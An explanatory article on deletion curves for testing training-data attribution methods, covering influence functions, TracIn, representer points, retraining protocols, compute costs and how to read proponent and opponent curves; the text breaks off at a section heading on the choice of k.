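# Deletion curves for evaluating training-data attribution

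## Attribution scores, proponents and opponents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training set contributed to a particular output. If a filter for abusive comments lets an insult through, its maintainers may want to know which training comments led it to do so, and an attribution method gives them a ranked list. To check the list with a deletion curve, one removes the top examples, retrains the model, and plots how much the output changes as more examples are removed. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) defined these curves and used them to compare attribution methods on text classifiers.

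Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is further, usually shorter training that adapts a trained model to a narrower task, such as telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a classifier, it is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so training consists mostly of small steps in the opposite direction.

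An attribution method takes a trained model, its training set and one test example, which can be any example whose prediction someone wants to explain, and returns a number for each training example, called its attribution score. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) defines this as a function that maps a model, *n* training points and a test point to a list of *n* weights. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, extends the definition to allow scores for a whole set of reference examples. Under both definitions, a training example's score depends on the test example or reference set, so the same training example can matter a great deal for one test example and not at all for another.

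### Proponents and opponents

For deletion curves, the measured output is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A proponent is a training example scored as supporting that output, so removing it should lower the output, and an opponent is one scored as working against it, so removing it should raise the output. One test comment in the 2022 paper is toxic and tells its reader "you are too lazy to remember anything". The training set includes a comment that taunts people who are "too lazy to fix tags yourself" but is labelled non-toxic. This comment is an opponent, because training on it pushed the model towards treating insults about laziness as harmless, and so away from the correct class, "toxic". A training comment that mocked somebody's laziness and was labelled toxic would probably be a proponent.

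The terms "proponents" and "opponents" come from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which later papers usually cite under the name Pruthi. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) had used "helpful" and "harmful", but Garima and colleagues wanted more neutral terms for cases where the test example itself is mislabeled.

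Proponents often have the same label as the test example, but not always, and a training example with the same label can be an opponent. Koh and Liang show a handwritten 7 in a training set that makes a model less confident about another 7, because the two images are very different as inputs to the model. In a second experiment, some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs.

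From here on, positive scores mark proponents and negative scores mark opponents. Not all papers follow this convention, as the formulas will show.

### How the methods compute a score

Write *z* for a training example, *z′* for the test example, *L* for the loss, ∇*L* for its gradient and *θ* for the parameters.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into machine learning from robust statistics, start from a question about removal: how would the loss on *z′* change if the training set had lacked *z*? Koh and Liang avoid retraining by a piece of calculus. They give *z* a tiny extra weight *ε* in the training loss and ask how the best-fitting parameters move. At the optimum the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it has to be zero again after the change of weight; that requirement fixes the movement of the parameters, to a first approximation, at −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) for each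 unit of *ε*. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on *z′*. Removing *z* from a set of *n* examples is the same as setting *ε* to −1/*n*, so the predicted rise in test loss after removal is 1/*n* times

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

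The score is large when the two gradients point the same way, and larger still when they point in a direction where the parameters can move without much increasing the loss on the other training examples.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, took a different route. The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features *f* by a matrix of weights to get a raw score Φ for each class. Suppose that training also penalises large weights in that layer, with strength *λ*. Wherever training comes to rest, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the loss, and some algebra then shows that the weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. The raw score of class *j* on a test example therefore splits, without remainder, into one term per training example:

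R(z, z′) = αⱼ(z) · f(z)ᵀ f(z′), where αⱼ(z) = −(1/2λn) · ∂L(z)/∂Φⱼ(z)

The factor α is positive when a higher score for class *j* would have lowered the loss on *z*. With the usual classification loss, this happens when *z* has the label *j*. These representer values explain a class score rather than a loss, so a positive value marks a proponent only if *j* is the correct class. Garima and colleagues point out that if one explains the predicted class instead, proponents and opponents swap for every test example the model gets wrong.

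TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run itself. When training takes a step of size *η* on the example *z*, the parameters move by −*η*∇*L*(*z*), and to a first approximation the loss on *z′* falls by *η*∇*L*(*z*)·∇*L*(*z′*). Adding up these reductions over every step that used *z* gives its total contribution. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the usable version sums over saved checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers store at intervals during training:

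T(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimate for each training step with the actual change in loss on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the estimate for individual steps. Using only checkpoints instead of every step is a rougher approximation, and the scores vary with the choice of checkpoints.

Influence functions estimate what would happen without *z*, while TracIn estimates what *z* contributed along the path that training actually took. These quantities can differ, which matters for any removal test. If the training set holds two near-copies of a comment, for example, both may have contributed during training, yet deleting one may change nothing.

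Despite these differences, the formulas have a similar structure. Yeh and colleagues split each one into a measure of similarity between the training and test examples and factors for how strongly the loss reacts to the model's outputs. Tsai and colleagues derive much the same form, importance times similarity, from a set of axioms. As a result, training examples with a high loss get large scores for many different test examples. Garima and colleagues ran into this problem when classifying Wikipedia entries by topic, and dropped misclassified training examples from their lists of opponents to get a clearer pattern.

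### Why the last layer

Until recently, most people computed these scores on only the last layer of the network, because using every layer took too much computation and memory. The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters that Yeh and colleagues used in 2022, it would have about twelve quadrillion entries. Koh and Liang could use the Hessian without writing it out, but they still froze everything below the top layer of a large image network. Garima and colleagues also used only the last layer when they computed influence functions for comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. TracIn doesn't need a Hessian, but it needs a gradient as long as the parameter list for every training example at every checkpoint, so people often limited it to the last layer as well. Representer points are defined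 on the last layer.

Yeh and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that the restriction is often left implicit in the code. They argue that it makes the scores worse, and they propose computing TracIn on the word embeddings, the first layer, instead. Later work has tried to reduce the computation directly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the main approaches: approximations of the Hessian that take less computation, projections that reduce the dimension of gradients, and methods that follow the training trajectory. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used tools of this kind in *Under the Influence* to score five million sentences at a time for GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

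### A stray minus sign

The signs of attribution scores differ between papers, and some of the differences are only a matter of definition. Koh and Liang's basic quantity has a minus in front because it measures how *extra* weight on *z* changes the test loss. A helpful example therefore gets a negative value, and the sign must be flipped to match the convention used here. Sindlinger and colleagues mention the flip in a footnote. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) makes the same flip for text classifiers, so a positive score means removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

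In their 2022 deletion-curve paper, Yeh and colleagues print the TracIn formula with a leading minus sign. This contradicts their next paragraph, which calls training examples with positive influence proponents. The original formula of Garima and colleagues has no minus sign, and its derivation rules one out, since a positive dot product means that the step on *z* reduced the loss on *z′*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, derives the same sign from the same step.

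The paper's numbers also fit only the original version. Yeh and colleagues report a score of −9.2 for the two comments about laziness, of which the word "lazy" alone accounts for −7.6. The comments use the word similarly but have opposite labels, so their gradients should point in opposite directions and the plain dot product should be negative, as it is. With the printed minus, the score would be +9.2, and a comment labelled non-toxic would count as support for a "toxic" prediction. A few lines later, the paper gives each word's contribution as the dot product with no minus. The printed minus looks like a misprint, not a different convention, but anyone who implemented that equation and then removed the "top proponents" would remove opponents instead, and the deletion curve would be upside down. The paper also prints influence functions with a minus, and the same caution applies there.

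### Why scores need a test

There is no list of true influences to check a method's scores against. The formulas are derived mathematically, but the derivations assume conditions that neural networks mostly violate. Influence functions assume that the model has reached a minimum of its loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that practitioners rarely train networks that far, and that the standard fixes to the Hessian change what the formula estimates. Representer points require refitting the last layer, so they may describe a model slightly different from the one in use.

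Looking at the top-ranked examples does not settle much either. Garima and colleagues reported that TracIn's proponents for handwritten digits resembled the test digits, but an image similarity search would also return similar images, without any information about how the model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues looked for the training sentences behind a model's grasp of reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself". All of the top ten results from keyword search, which never consults the model, contained the construction, compared with about 30% for the best attribution method. Keyword search would therefore be the better method if the goal were to find relevant-looking text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the general objection that attribution is meant to find causal influence, which is different from overlap in wording.

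High-scoring sentences can also look like poor matches and still have influenced the model. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts such as the capital of France, only 19% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both the country and the city, while 66% mentioned just one of them. This could mean that the attribution method failed. But sentences with one name are far more common than sentences with both, and a small model may well have learned part of its answer from them. Only an intervention on the training data can distinguish between these explanations.

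### Deleting cases and refitting

Statisticians were deleting data points to measure their influence long before deep networks existed. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) covered such diagnostics at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. The method deletes one case, fits the line again and measures how far the estimates move. A point with a strong effect on the line is then easy to spot, even if it looked unremarkable in the data table. In linear regression this takes little computation, because the result of the refit can be calculated from quantities known after the first fit. The datasets were also small; Koh and Liang cite an early example with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Yeh and colleagues adopted both the idea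 and the name, calling their test "case deletion diagnostics".

For a trained model, the corresponding quantity is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the output when one training example is removed and the model is retrained. Influence functions are meant to approximate this effect, so Koh and Liang tested them against it. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely over the 500 images with the largest scores. For a small convolutional network, the correlation over the top 100 was 0.86. This is good, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and each retraining started from the already trained model instead of from scratch.

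Checking every example this way is impractical for datasets of realistic size. The toxicity classifier in the 2022 paper had 50,000 training comments, so measuring every leave-one-out effect would take 50,000 rounds of fine-tuning, and each effect may be tiny. Yeh and colleagues also doubted that single removals were the right thing to measure. Correcting a wrong prediction often requires changing more than one training example. In a network, unlike a regression, the result of training also depends on the initial weights, so one retrained model is a poor guide to the effect of one deletion. They therefore removed examples in groups of increasing size and averaged the results over several retrained models for each group.

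## How a deletion curve is computed

Computing a deletion curve requires a training set, a fixed training recipe, an attribution method and some test examples. In the toxicity experiment of Yeh and colleagues, the training set held 50,000 comments, and the recipe was to fine-tune BERT-small, a much smaller relative of BERT-base, for 20 passes through them. The steps below use their numbers.

1. Choose the test examples. Yeh and colleagues drew 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic comments at random from 20,000 that they had kept out of training.
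2. Fine-tune the model on the full training set and record the probability it gives to the correct class of each test comment.
3. Take one test comment, compute the attribution score of every training comment for it, and sort the training comments by score.
4. Remove the *k* comments with the highest scores, which are the top *k* proponents. Start with *k* = 10.
5. Fine-tune again on the remaining comments, from the same pretrained weights and with the same settings, and record the new probability of the correct class.
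6. Repeat step 5 until there are ten runs, each with its own random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), and average them.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for *k* = 20, 30 and so on up to 100.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with the opponents, starting from the most negative score.
9. Repeat steps 3 to 8 for the other 39 test comments. For each *k*, average the changes in probability over all 40, and plot the averages against *k*.

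The scores come from the model trained on the full training set and are not recomputed after each removal, so the top 20 examples always include the top 10. The training settings also stay the same for each retraining, because changing the learning rate, for example, would itself change the output, regardless of which examples were removed.

Yeh and colleagues used the same procedure on two other tasks. For AG News, a collection of news items, they tested 100 items, 25 from each of its four topics. MNLI is a set of 433,000 sentence pairs for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For MNLI, they fine-tuned BERT-base, tested 30 pairs, and used eleven values of *k* between 20 and 5,000.

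### The formulas

Write p(z′; θ) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the correct class of the test example z′. Let θ be the parameters after training on everything, θ₊ₖ the parameters after training without the top *k* proponents, and θ₋ₖ the parameters after training without the top *k* opponents. Then

DEL+(z′, k) = E[ p(z′; θ₊ₖ) − p(z′; θ) ]

DEL-(z′, k) = E[ p(z′; θ₋ₖ) − p(z′; θ) ]

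where E is the average over retraining runs. If the attribution method works, DEL+ should be negative and DEL- positive. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the full model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, and that the ten models trained without the top ten proponents give it 0.84 on average. Then DEL+ at *k* = 10 is −0.06.

To compare methods by a single number, Yeh and colleagues average over the *m* values of *k* that they tried:

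AUC-DEL+(z′) = (1/m) Σⱼ DEL+(z′, kⱼ)

AUC-DEL-(z′) = (1/m) Σⱼ DEL-(z′, kⱼ)

If DEL+ fell in a straight line from −0.02 at *k* = 10 to −0.20 at *k* = 100, AUC-DEL+ would be −0.11. AUC stands for "area under the curve", but the formula doesn't include the gaps between the values of *k*, so the result depends on the values chosen.

The formula doesn't specify whether the baseline p(z′; θ) should come from the original model alone or from several models trained on the full data. For some test examples, this choice makes a large difference. In a separate experiment, Yeh and colleagues took 40 comments that their toxicity model had misclassified with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. When they fine-tuned again with nothing removed, the new model got a comment right 30% of the time. If the baseline came from the original model alone, this improvement would look like an effect of deletion. Heo,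 Rosser and Kim (2026) avoid the problem in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* by running every seed once with no removals and subtracting that result from the other runs with the same seed.

### Where the retraining starts

"Retraining" can mean three different things, depending on the weights from which the new run starts.

Yeh and colleagues start each run from the pretrained BERT weights. This saves a great deal of computation, but it means the curve measures only the influence of the fine-tuning data. Removing any of the 50,000 comments does not affect what BERT learned from the large body of general text used in pretraining. If BERT learned from that text that "lazy" is often an insult, deleting every comment about laziness will not undo it. Heo and colleagues likewise reload GPT-2's pretrained weights for each run.

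Starting from random weights removes this limit, because the model then learns everything from the training set under test. Yeh and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on AG News, using a convolutional network with about 21,000 parameters, excluding word embeddings. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* also describes retraining from scratch, with the original model's hyperparameters, as a check on a quicker test. Most researchers cannot retrain a large pretrained model from scratch.

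Researchers can study an earlier stage of training directly by deleting examples from that stage and rerunning all the later stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They trained a network for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 or 60 degrees, and then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They deleted images from the first set and tested on digits from the second, so deleting an image could affect the test results only if its influence survived the second stage.

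The third option is to train the finished model a little longer without the deleted examples. Koh and Liang checked their convolutional network this way. Bae and colleagues object that the result may reflect the extra training steps more than the missing examples, especially if the network had not converged.

Even when a network has fully converged, retraining after a deletion can give different results depending on whether it continues from the trained parameters or restarts from the original starting point. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) calls these two schemes warm-start and cold-start retraining. Both reach the same parameters for a model whose loss has a single minimum, such as regularised logistic regression. But a network with more parameters than training examples has many minima. If it fits every training example perfectly, it still fits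 the remaining ones perfectly after one is deleted, so a warm start leaves the parameters unchanged. A cold start trains without the deleted example from the beginning and may well settle in a different minimum.

Computing a deletion curve means rerunning fine-tuning from the start, which matters when comparing attribution methods. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that influence functions resemble fine-tuning near the final weights more than retraining from the start. An influence function can therefore do badly on a deletion curve partly because it estimates something different. The deletion curve is the right test for someone who wants to know what would happen if they cleaned their data and trained again.

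### One ranking for each test example, or one for all

In the 2022 protocol, every test example has its own ranking, deletions and retrained models, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of test examples.

Heo and colleagues use a single ranking instead. They cut the WikiText-2 corpus into blocks of 512 tokens, add up each training block's scores over 50 validation blocks, and remove the 50 to 300 training blocks with the largest sums. They then measure perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better, on the same 50 validation blocks. Testing one attribution method at one setting takes 30 runs, because there are six removal sizes and five seeds for each size. Using a separate ranking for each validation block would take 1,500 runs.

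The sum, however, estimates a training block's total effect across all the validation blocks. A training block that strongly helps one validation block and strongly harms another gets a total near zero and stays in the training set, although it would rank first among the proponents of one and the opponents of the other. A method that is good at finding broadly useful text can therefore do well on this test without being able to explain any single prediction.

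*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes a compromise for diffusion models, which generate images or sound by removing noise step by step. Each of 20 generated items gets its own list of the most influential 2% of the training data, but the data on all 20 lists, up to 40% of the total, is removed at once before the model is retrained from scratch. Six repetitions of this process cover all 20 items. One drawback is that an item may change because of data deleted for another item. Methods whose lists overlap more also delete less data in total.

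The choice of test examples also matters. Yeh and colleagues drew theirs at random within each class. Bae and colleagues took only examples that the full model classified correctly with all five seeds, and counted how many flipped to a wrong answer after the top proponents were removed. A count of flips is easy to understand but misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55, which DEL+ records as −0.40.

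### Deleting or replacing

Deletion makes the training set smaller. If the number of epochs stays the same, the model also takes fewer training steps, and the output may change for that reason alone. This hardly matters in the toxicity experiment, where 100 comments are 0.2% of the data, and even 5,000 pairs are only a little over 1% of MNLI. It matters more in *LoRIF* (2026), which removes up to a quarter of a GPT-2 model's training data. *LoRIF* warns that the differences it measures from the full model include this effect. Its comparison of two attribution methods is not affected in the same way, because both methods remove the same number of examples and therefore the same number of training steps.

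Replacing examples instead of deleting them keeps the training set the same size. In their experiment on misclassified comments, Yeh and colleagues also replaced only the most harmful word in each top opponent with a blank filler token. Doing this to 200 opponents fixed about as many mistakes (70%) as deleting 50 opponents (73%). This suggests that one word can account for much of an opponent's effect, though apparently not all of it.

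A more drastic replacement gives the model something new to learn. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether four open-weight language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then compared the effects of deleting those examples, doubling their weight, and rewriting their responses. Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses either to decline or to answer shifted the models' behavior in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

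The experiment supports the claim that the selected examples are good places to intervene, which is weaker than the claim that the scores predict the effect of removing them. Luo and colleagues point out that a rewritten response contributes a different gradient, so the formula behind the score no longer applies to it. Deletion more directly tests whether an attribution score correctly describes the effect of the existing data.

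### Seeds

Even when no data is removed, results vary between training runs because the data order and the initial values of any new layers differ. Averaging over ten independent runs with different seeds reduces the random error only to about a third of that of a single run. Yeh and colleagues used ten seeds, Heo and colleagues five, and Bae and colleagues three. Smaller effects relative to the noise require more seeds.

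One can also remove some of the noise before averaging. In the *LoRIF* experiments, a run with deletions shares its initial weights and data order with a full-data run under the same seed, so most of the noise cancels in the difference between the two runs. If deleting one example moved all later examples forward by one place, every later batch would have different contents. In a test of single deletions, the experimenters therefore left a gap, training on a batch of seven examples instead of eight.

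*MAGIC* (2025) takes this further and fixes all the randomness, a setting it calls "single-model" attribution. The goal is then to predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas an average over seeds describes the training recipe in general. Single-model attribution may be more useful to the maintainers of a comment filter, who have one model in service, but the results may not hold for the next model they train.

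### Why remove many examples instead of one

At *k* = 1, DEL+ would be the leave-one-out effect of the top proponent, averaged over seeds. Bae and colleagues give the general form of this average for a training example *z* and any measured output *f*:

E[ f(z′; θ without z) ] − E[ f(z′; θ) ]

Deletion curves start at 10 or 20 removals rather than one because Yeh and colleagues had doubts about single removals. Later results support those doubts. Bae and colleagues compared the predictions of several attribution methods with the results of actual retraining, and every method was much less accurate when only one example was removed than when a larger random part of the data was. They put this down to the retraining noise, which can easily exceed the effect of a single example.

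A drawback of removing groups is that the curve depends on the scores only through which examples are in each top *k*. A method could overstate every effect a hundredfold and still produce an excellent curve. Swapping the third and seventh proponents does not change the curve either if the smallest *k* is 10. The test never removes the examples in the middle of the ranking, which are nearly all of them.

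Leave-one-out tests can cover these examples if one picks them without looking at the scores. *LoRIF* chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random and trained GPT-2 models without each one in turn. It repeated this with 50 seeds and added a full-data run for each seed, for a total of 2,550 runs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.36 for one method and 0.40 for the other.

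Both methods and all 487 test passages used the same 2,550 runs, since the choice of what to delete didn't depend on the method or the passage. Deletion curves can't share runs this way because what they delete depends on both. The group-removal test in the same paper covered only ten passages but needed 480 runs, besides the full-data ones, because it used two methods, two ends of the ranking, four removal sizes and three seeds for each passage.

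### What the test costs

Yeh and colleagues count 40 × 6 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 48,000 fine-tuning runs for their toxicity and AG News experiments. Each run took 10 to 20 minutes on a V100, a data-centre GPU, so the total is 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, or 11 to 22 months on a single GPU. For MNLI they count 30 × 3 × 11 × 2 × 10 = 19,800 runs. Each took about 320 minutes of TPU time (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips), so the total is about 105,600 TPU-hours, or 12 years on one device.

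| Factor | Toxicity | Entailment | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 40 | 30 | A separate ranking for each one; a shared ranking makes this 1 |
| Attribution methods | 6 | 3 | Each method deletes different examples |
| Values of *k* | 10 | 11 | How finely and how far to draw the curve |
| Directions | 2 | 2 | Proponents and opponents |
| Retrainings | 10 | 10 | The number of seeds |
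| Time per run | 10–20 GPU-minutes | about 320 TPU-minutes | Model size, data size and starting weights |
| Total | 8,000–16,000 GPU-hours | about 105,600 TPU-hours | |

The count of 48,000 runs fits the toxicity experiment but not AG News, which had 100 test items. With the other factors unchanged, AG News alone would take 120,000 runs and 20,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. The results table for both tasks lists seven methods, so the toxicity figure is probably a little low too.

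Since the factors multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the total compute in proportion. A shared ranking would cut the 48,000 runs to 1,200, or 200 to 400 GPU-hours. Tsai and colleagues reused the test on two image datasets as well as the toxicity and AG News data, and plotted only DEL-, which halves the compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 test examples, six values of *k* and three seeds, for 1,800 runs per method on each task. Training from scratch instead of fine-tuning doesn't change the number of runs, but it can make each run take much longer.

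Computing the scores takes very little time, and nearly all the computation goes into testing whether they are right. Yeh and colleagues timed TracIn on the word embeddings of their small convolutional network, and their figures work out to under seven minutes for 50,000 training examples and ten test examples. On MNLI they tested only the three most efficient methods, and they cite the amount of computation the deletion test needs as a reason for not trying more kinds of models and data. It has also led other researchers to look for substitutes that need less retraining or none.

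## How to read proponent and opponent curves

For each task, Yeh and colleagues drew one panel for opponents and one for proponents, with a line for each attribution method. A line at zero means retraining without the chosen examples made no difference on average. DEL+ should be negative and DEL- positive, so the better of two methods has the lower line in the proponent panel and the higher line in the opponent panel.

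Proponent and opponent curves are easy to mix up. At one point, the text of the 2022 paper gives a version of TracIn an AUC-DEL- of −0.065 and an AUC-DEL+ of 0.046, which would mean that it ranked examples the wrong way round. A table in the same paper reverses the labels, and only the table's labels fit the paper's conclusion that this version is an improvement.

Other papers use different names for the two ends of the ranking. *Towards Dys-XAI* (2026) compares removing "high influence" and "low influence" training samples for a model that assesses the severity of dysarthria, a speech disorder. "Low influence" here means the most negative scores, not scores near zero, so removing these samples should improve the model's performance.

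### The ceiling and the floor

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far either line can go. If the full model gives the correct class a probability *p*, removing opponents can at best raise it to 1, and removing proponents can at most lower it to 0:

DEL- ≤ 1 − p and DEL+ ≥ −p

For a comment that starts at 0.95, DEL- can't exceed 0.05, however good the attribution method is, while DEL+ can fall as far as −0.95. For a misclassified comment that starts at 0.20, the limits are 0.80 and −0.20. A DEL- of 0.04 is therefore 80% of the maximum for the first comment but only 5% for the second.

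The same limits hold for averages over test examples, with the mean starting probability in place of *p*, so they can be used to bound that mean when a paper doesn't report it. An averaged DEL- of 0.15 implies a mean starting probability of at most 0.85, because a probability can't rise above 1. Yeh and colleagues report an AUC-DEL- of about 0.15 for their best methods on toxicity, so their 40 test comments started at about 0.85 or less on average, even though the classifier was 96% accurate. This may be because half of the test comments were toxic, and toxic comments are rarer in the data and probably harder to classify.

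The highest point of the opponent line gives a tighter upper limit on the mean starting probability than the line's average does. If the line reaches 0.25 at any *k*, the mean starting probability was at most 0.75. The proponent line gives a lower limit. If it falls to −0.40, the mean starting probability was at least 0.40.

### Saturation

Probabilities also become hard to move well before they reach 0 or 1. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters. Call this difference, correct class minus wrong class, the logit *s*. Then

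p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The sigmoid function, which converts a logit to a probability, is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A logit that falls from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a change of 0.016. A logit that falls from 0 to −2 lowers it from 0.50 to 0.12, a change of 0.38. Both logits fall by 2, but the second fall changes the plotted probability more than twenty times as much.

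Saturation can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. Suppose one comment starts at a logit of 4 and another at 0, and every ten removals lower each logit by 0.5.

| Proponents removed | DEL+, starting at logit 4 (p = 0.98) | DEL+, starting at logit 0 (p = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| 20 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| 50 | −0.16 | −0.42 |
| 100 | −0.71 | −0.49 |

The confident prediction seems barely affected by the first deletions and then drops sharply, while the borderline one drops immediately and levels off near its floor. Yet the removed examples were equally influential in both cases, as measured by the logit.

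In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and tried to predict each model's output from the list of images in its subset. The models classified more than 30% of the test images either always correctly or always incorrectly, whichever subset they had seen, so correctness had no variation to explain for those images. The probability of the correct class was not ideal either. They settled on the margin, the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the other classes. The margin has no upper or lower limit, and it is positive when the model is right. Of the four outputs they compared, it was also the only one whose variation between retrained models looked like a normal distribution, which suited their statistical method.

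On a deletion curve drawn with logits or margins, a fall from 6 to 4 looks the same size as a fall from 0 to −2, which makes these units better for judging whether a method found influential examples. The maintainers of a comment filter may still prefer probabilities, because a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982, which will hardly ever change what the filter does.

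The output plotted on the vertical axis can differ from the one the attribution method uses to compute its scores. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared the loss, the margin and the logit as outputs for computing scores, and found little difference between them.

### What the shapes suggest

A steep early change means that a few examples had a large effect on the prediction and that the method ranked them near the top. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) gives an extreme case. A sentiment classifier wrongly called a favourable film review negative, and the paper's algorithm found that the prediction would reverse if one training example were removed, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs. This training review is an opponent of the correct class, so the opponent line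 would rise at *k* = 1. The rise could be small if the prediction started near 0.5, where a very small change can flip it.

A line that stays near zero and drops late has several possible causes. The method may have ranked the important examples too low. The test examples may have started with high probabilities, as in the left-hand column of the table. The training set may contain many examples that have similar effects, so the output changes only when most of them are gone. If the curve covers the removal of a large part of the training set, the model may be getting worse at everything, which a random-removal baseline would reveal.

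A flat line is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the method failed or that there was little to find. If another method's line falls on the same plot, influential examples existed and the method with the flat line missed them. If every line is flat, the plot doesn't show which explanation is right. This happened when Yeh and colleagues limited removals to the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap with the test comment. All the lines stayed close to zero, slightly on the wrong side in both panels. The paper concludes that none of the methods could find influential comments without word overlap, but the pool may not have contained any.

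Some tasks probably produce flat curves more often than others. Yang and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, and found them for about 80% of film reviews but only about 10% of graded essays. Even a good method might therefore produce a nearly flat curve on the essays.

Curves can also level off after a large change. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) removed the top 1, 2, 3 and 5% of training images for each image generated by a diffusion model. The effect grew with each larger removal, but its growth may have begun to slow beyond 3%. One explanation is that the remaining images had little influence on the generated one. A probability curve may also level off because the probability is already close to 0 or 1.

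### Wrong signs

Large changes of the wrong sign in both panels usually indicate a sign error, such as one caused by implementing the misprinted TracIn formula. In that case, the ranking may be good once reversed. Small changes of the wrong sign may just be retraining noise, which *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows how to estimate and correct for.

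Sometimes both lines lie on the same side of zero, so only one has the wrong sign. The baseline could cause this. DEL+ and DEL- subtract the same starting probability, and if that probability comes from a single training run and happened to be low, every point in both panels moves up by the same amount. Ilyas and colleagues made this error negligible by averaging their CIFAR-10 baseline over 10,000 models trained on the full data, but training that many models is impractical for most experiments.

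The gap between the lines, DEL- minus DEL+, should be positive and doesn't depend on the baseline. In a comparison of layers on a small news classifier, Yeh and colleagues report an AUC-DEL+ of 0.012 and an AUC-DEL- of 0.006 for TracIn on the third layer. For the last layer, the values are −0.016 and −0.032. The gaps are −0.006 and −0.016, so no change of baseline would make either layer's ranking look good, even though one value in each pair has the correct sign.

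### Why the two curves need not mirror each other

One reason a plot can look lopsided is that the two curves seldom have equal room to move. With an accurate, confident classifier, the proponent curve can fall far but the opponent curve can barely rise, so this asymmetry is expected even from a method that identifies proponents and opponents equally well.

The training data may also be lopsided, since a carefully labelled dataset may contain thousands of examples that support a prediction and only a handful that work against it. Removing the top 100 opponents would then quickly exhaust the real ones and continue with examples that hardly affect the prediction.

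A method can also be better at one end of the ranking than at the other. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) tested influence functions and a simpler measure, gradient similarity, on the training data of a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score texts. Removing the 30% of examples that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful lowered it only to about 56%. Influence functions did better at the harmful end, where pruning with them raised accuracy by up to 1.5% and gradient similarity did about as well as random pruning.

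Part of the 1.5% difference on the harmful examples may be noise. The two methods agreed strongly about which examples were worst, and removing similar data should give similar results. They agreed hardly more than chance on the most helpful examples, which fits the much larger difference there. A good proponent curve is weak evidence about a method's opponents, and a paper that plots only DEL-, as Tsai and colleagues do, does not test the method's proponents.

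### How the choice of k affects the AUC

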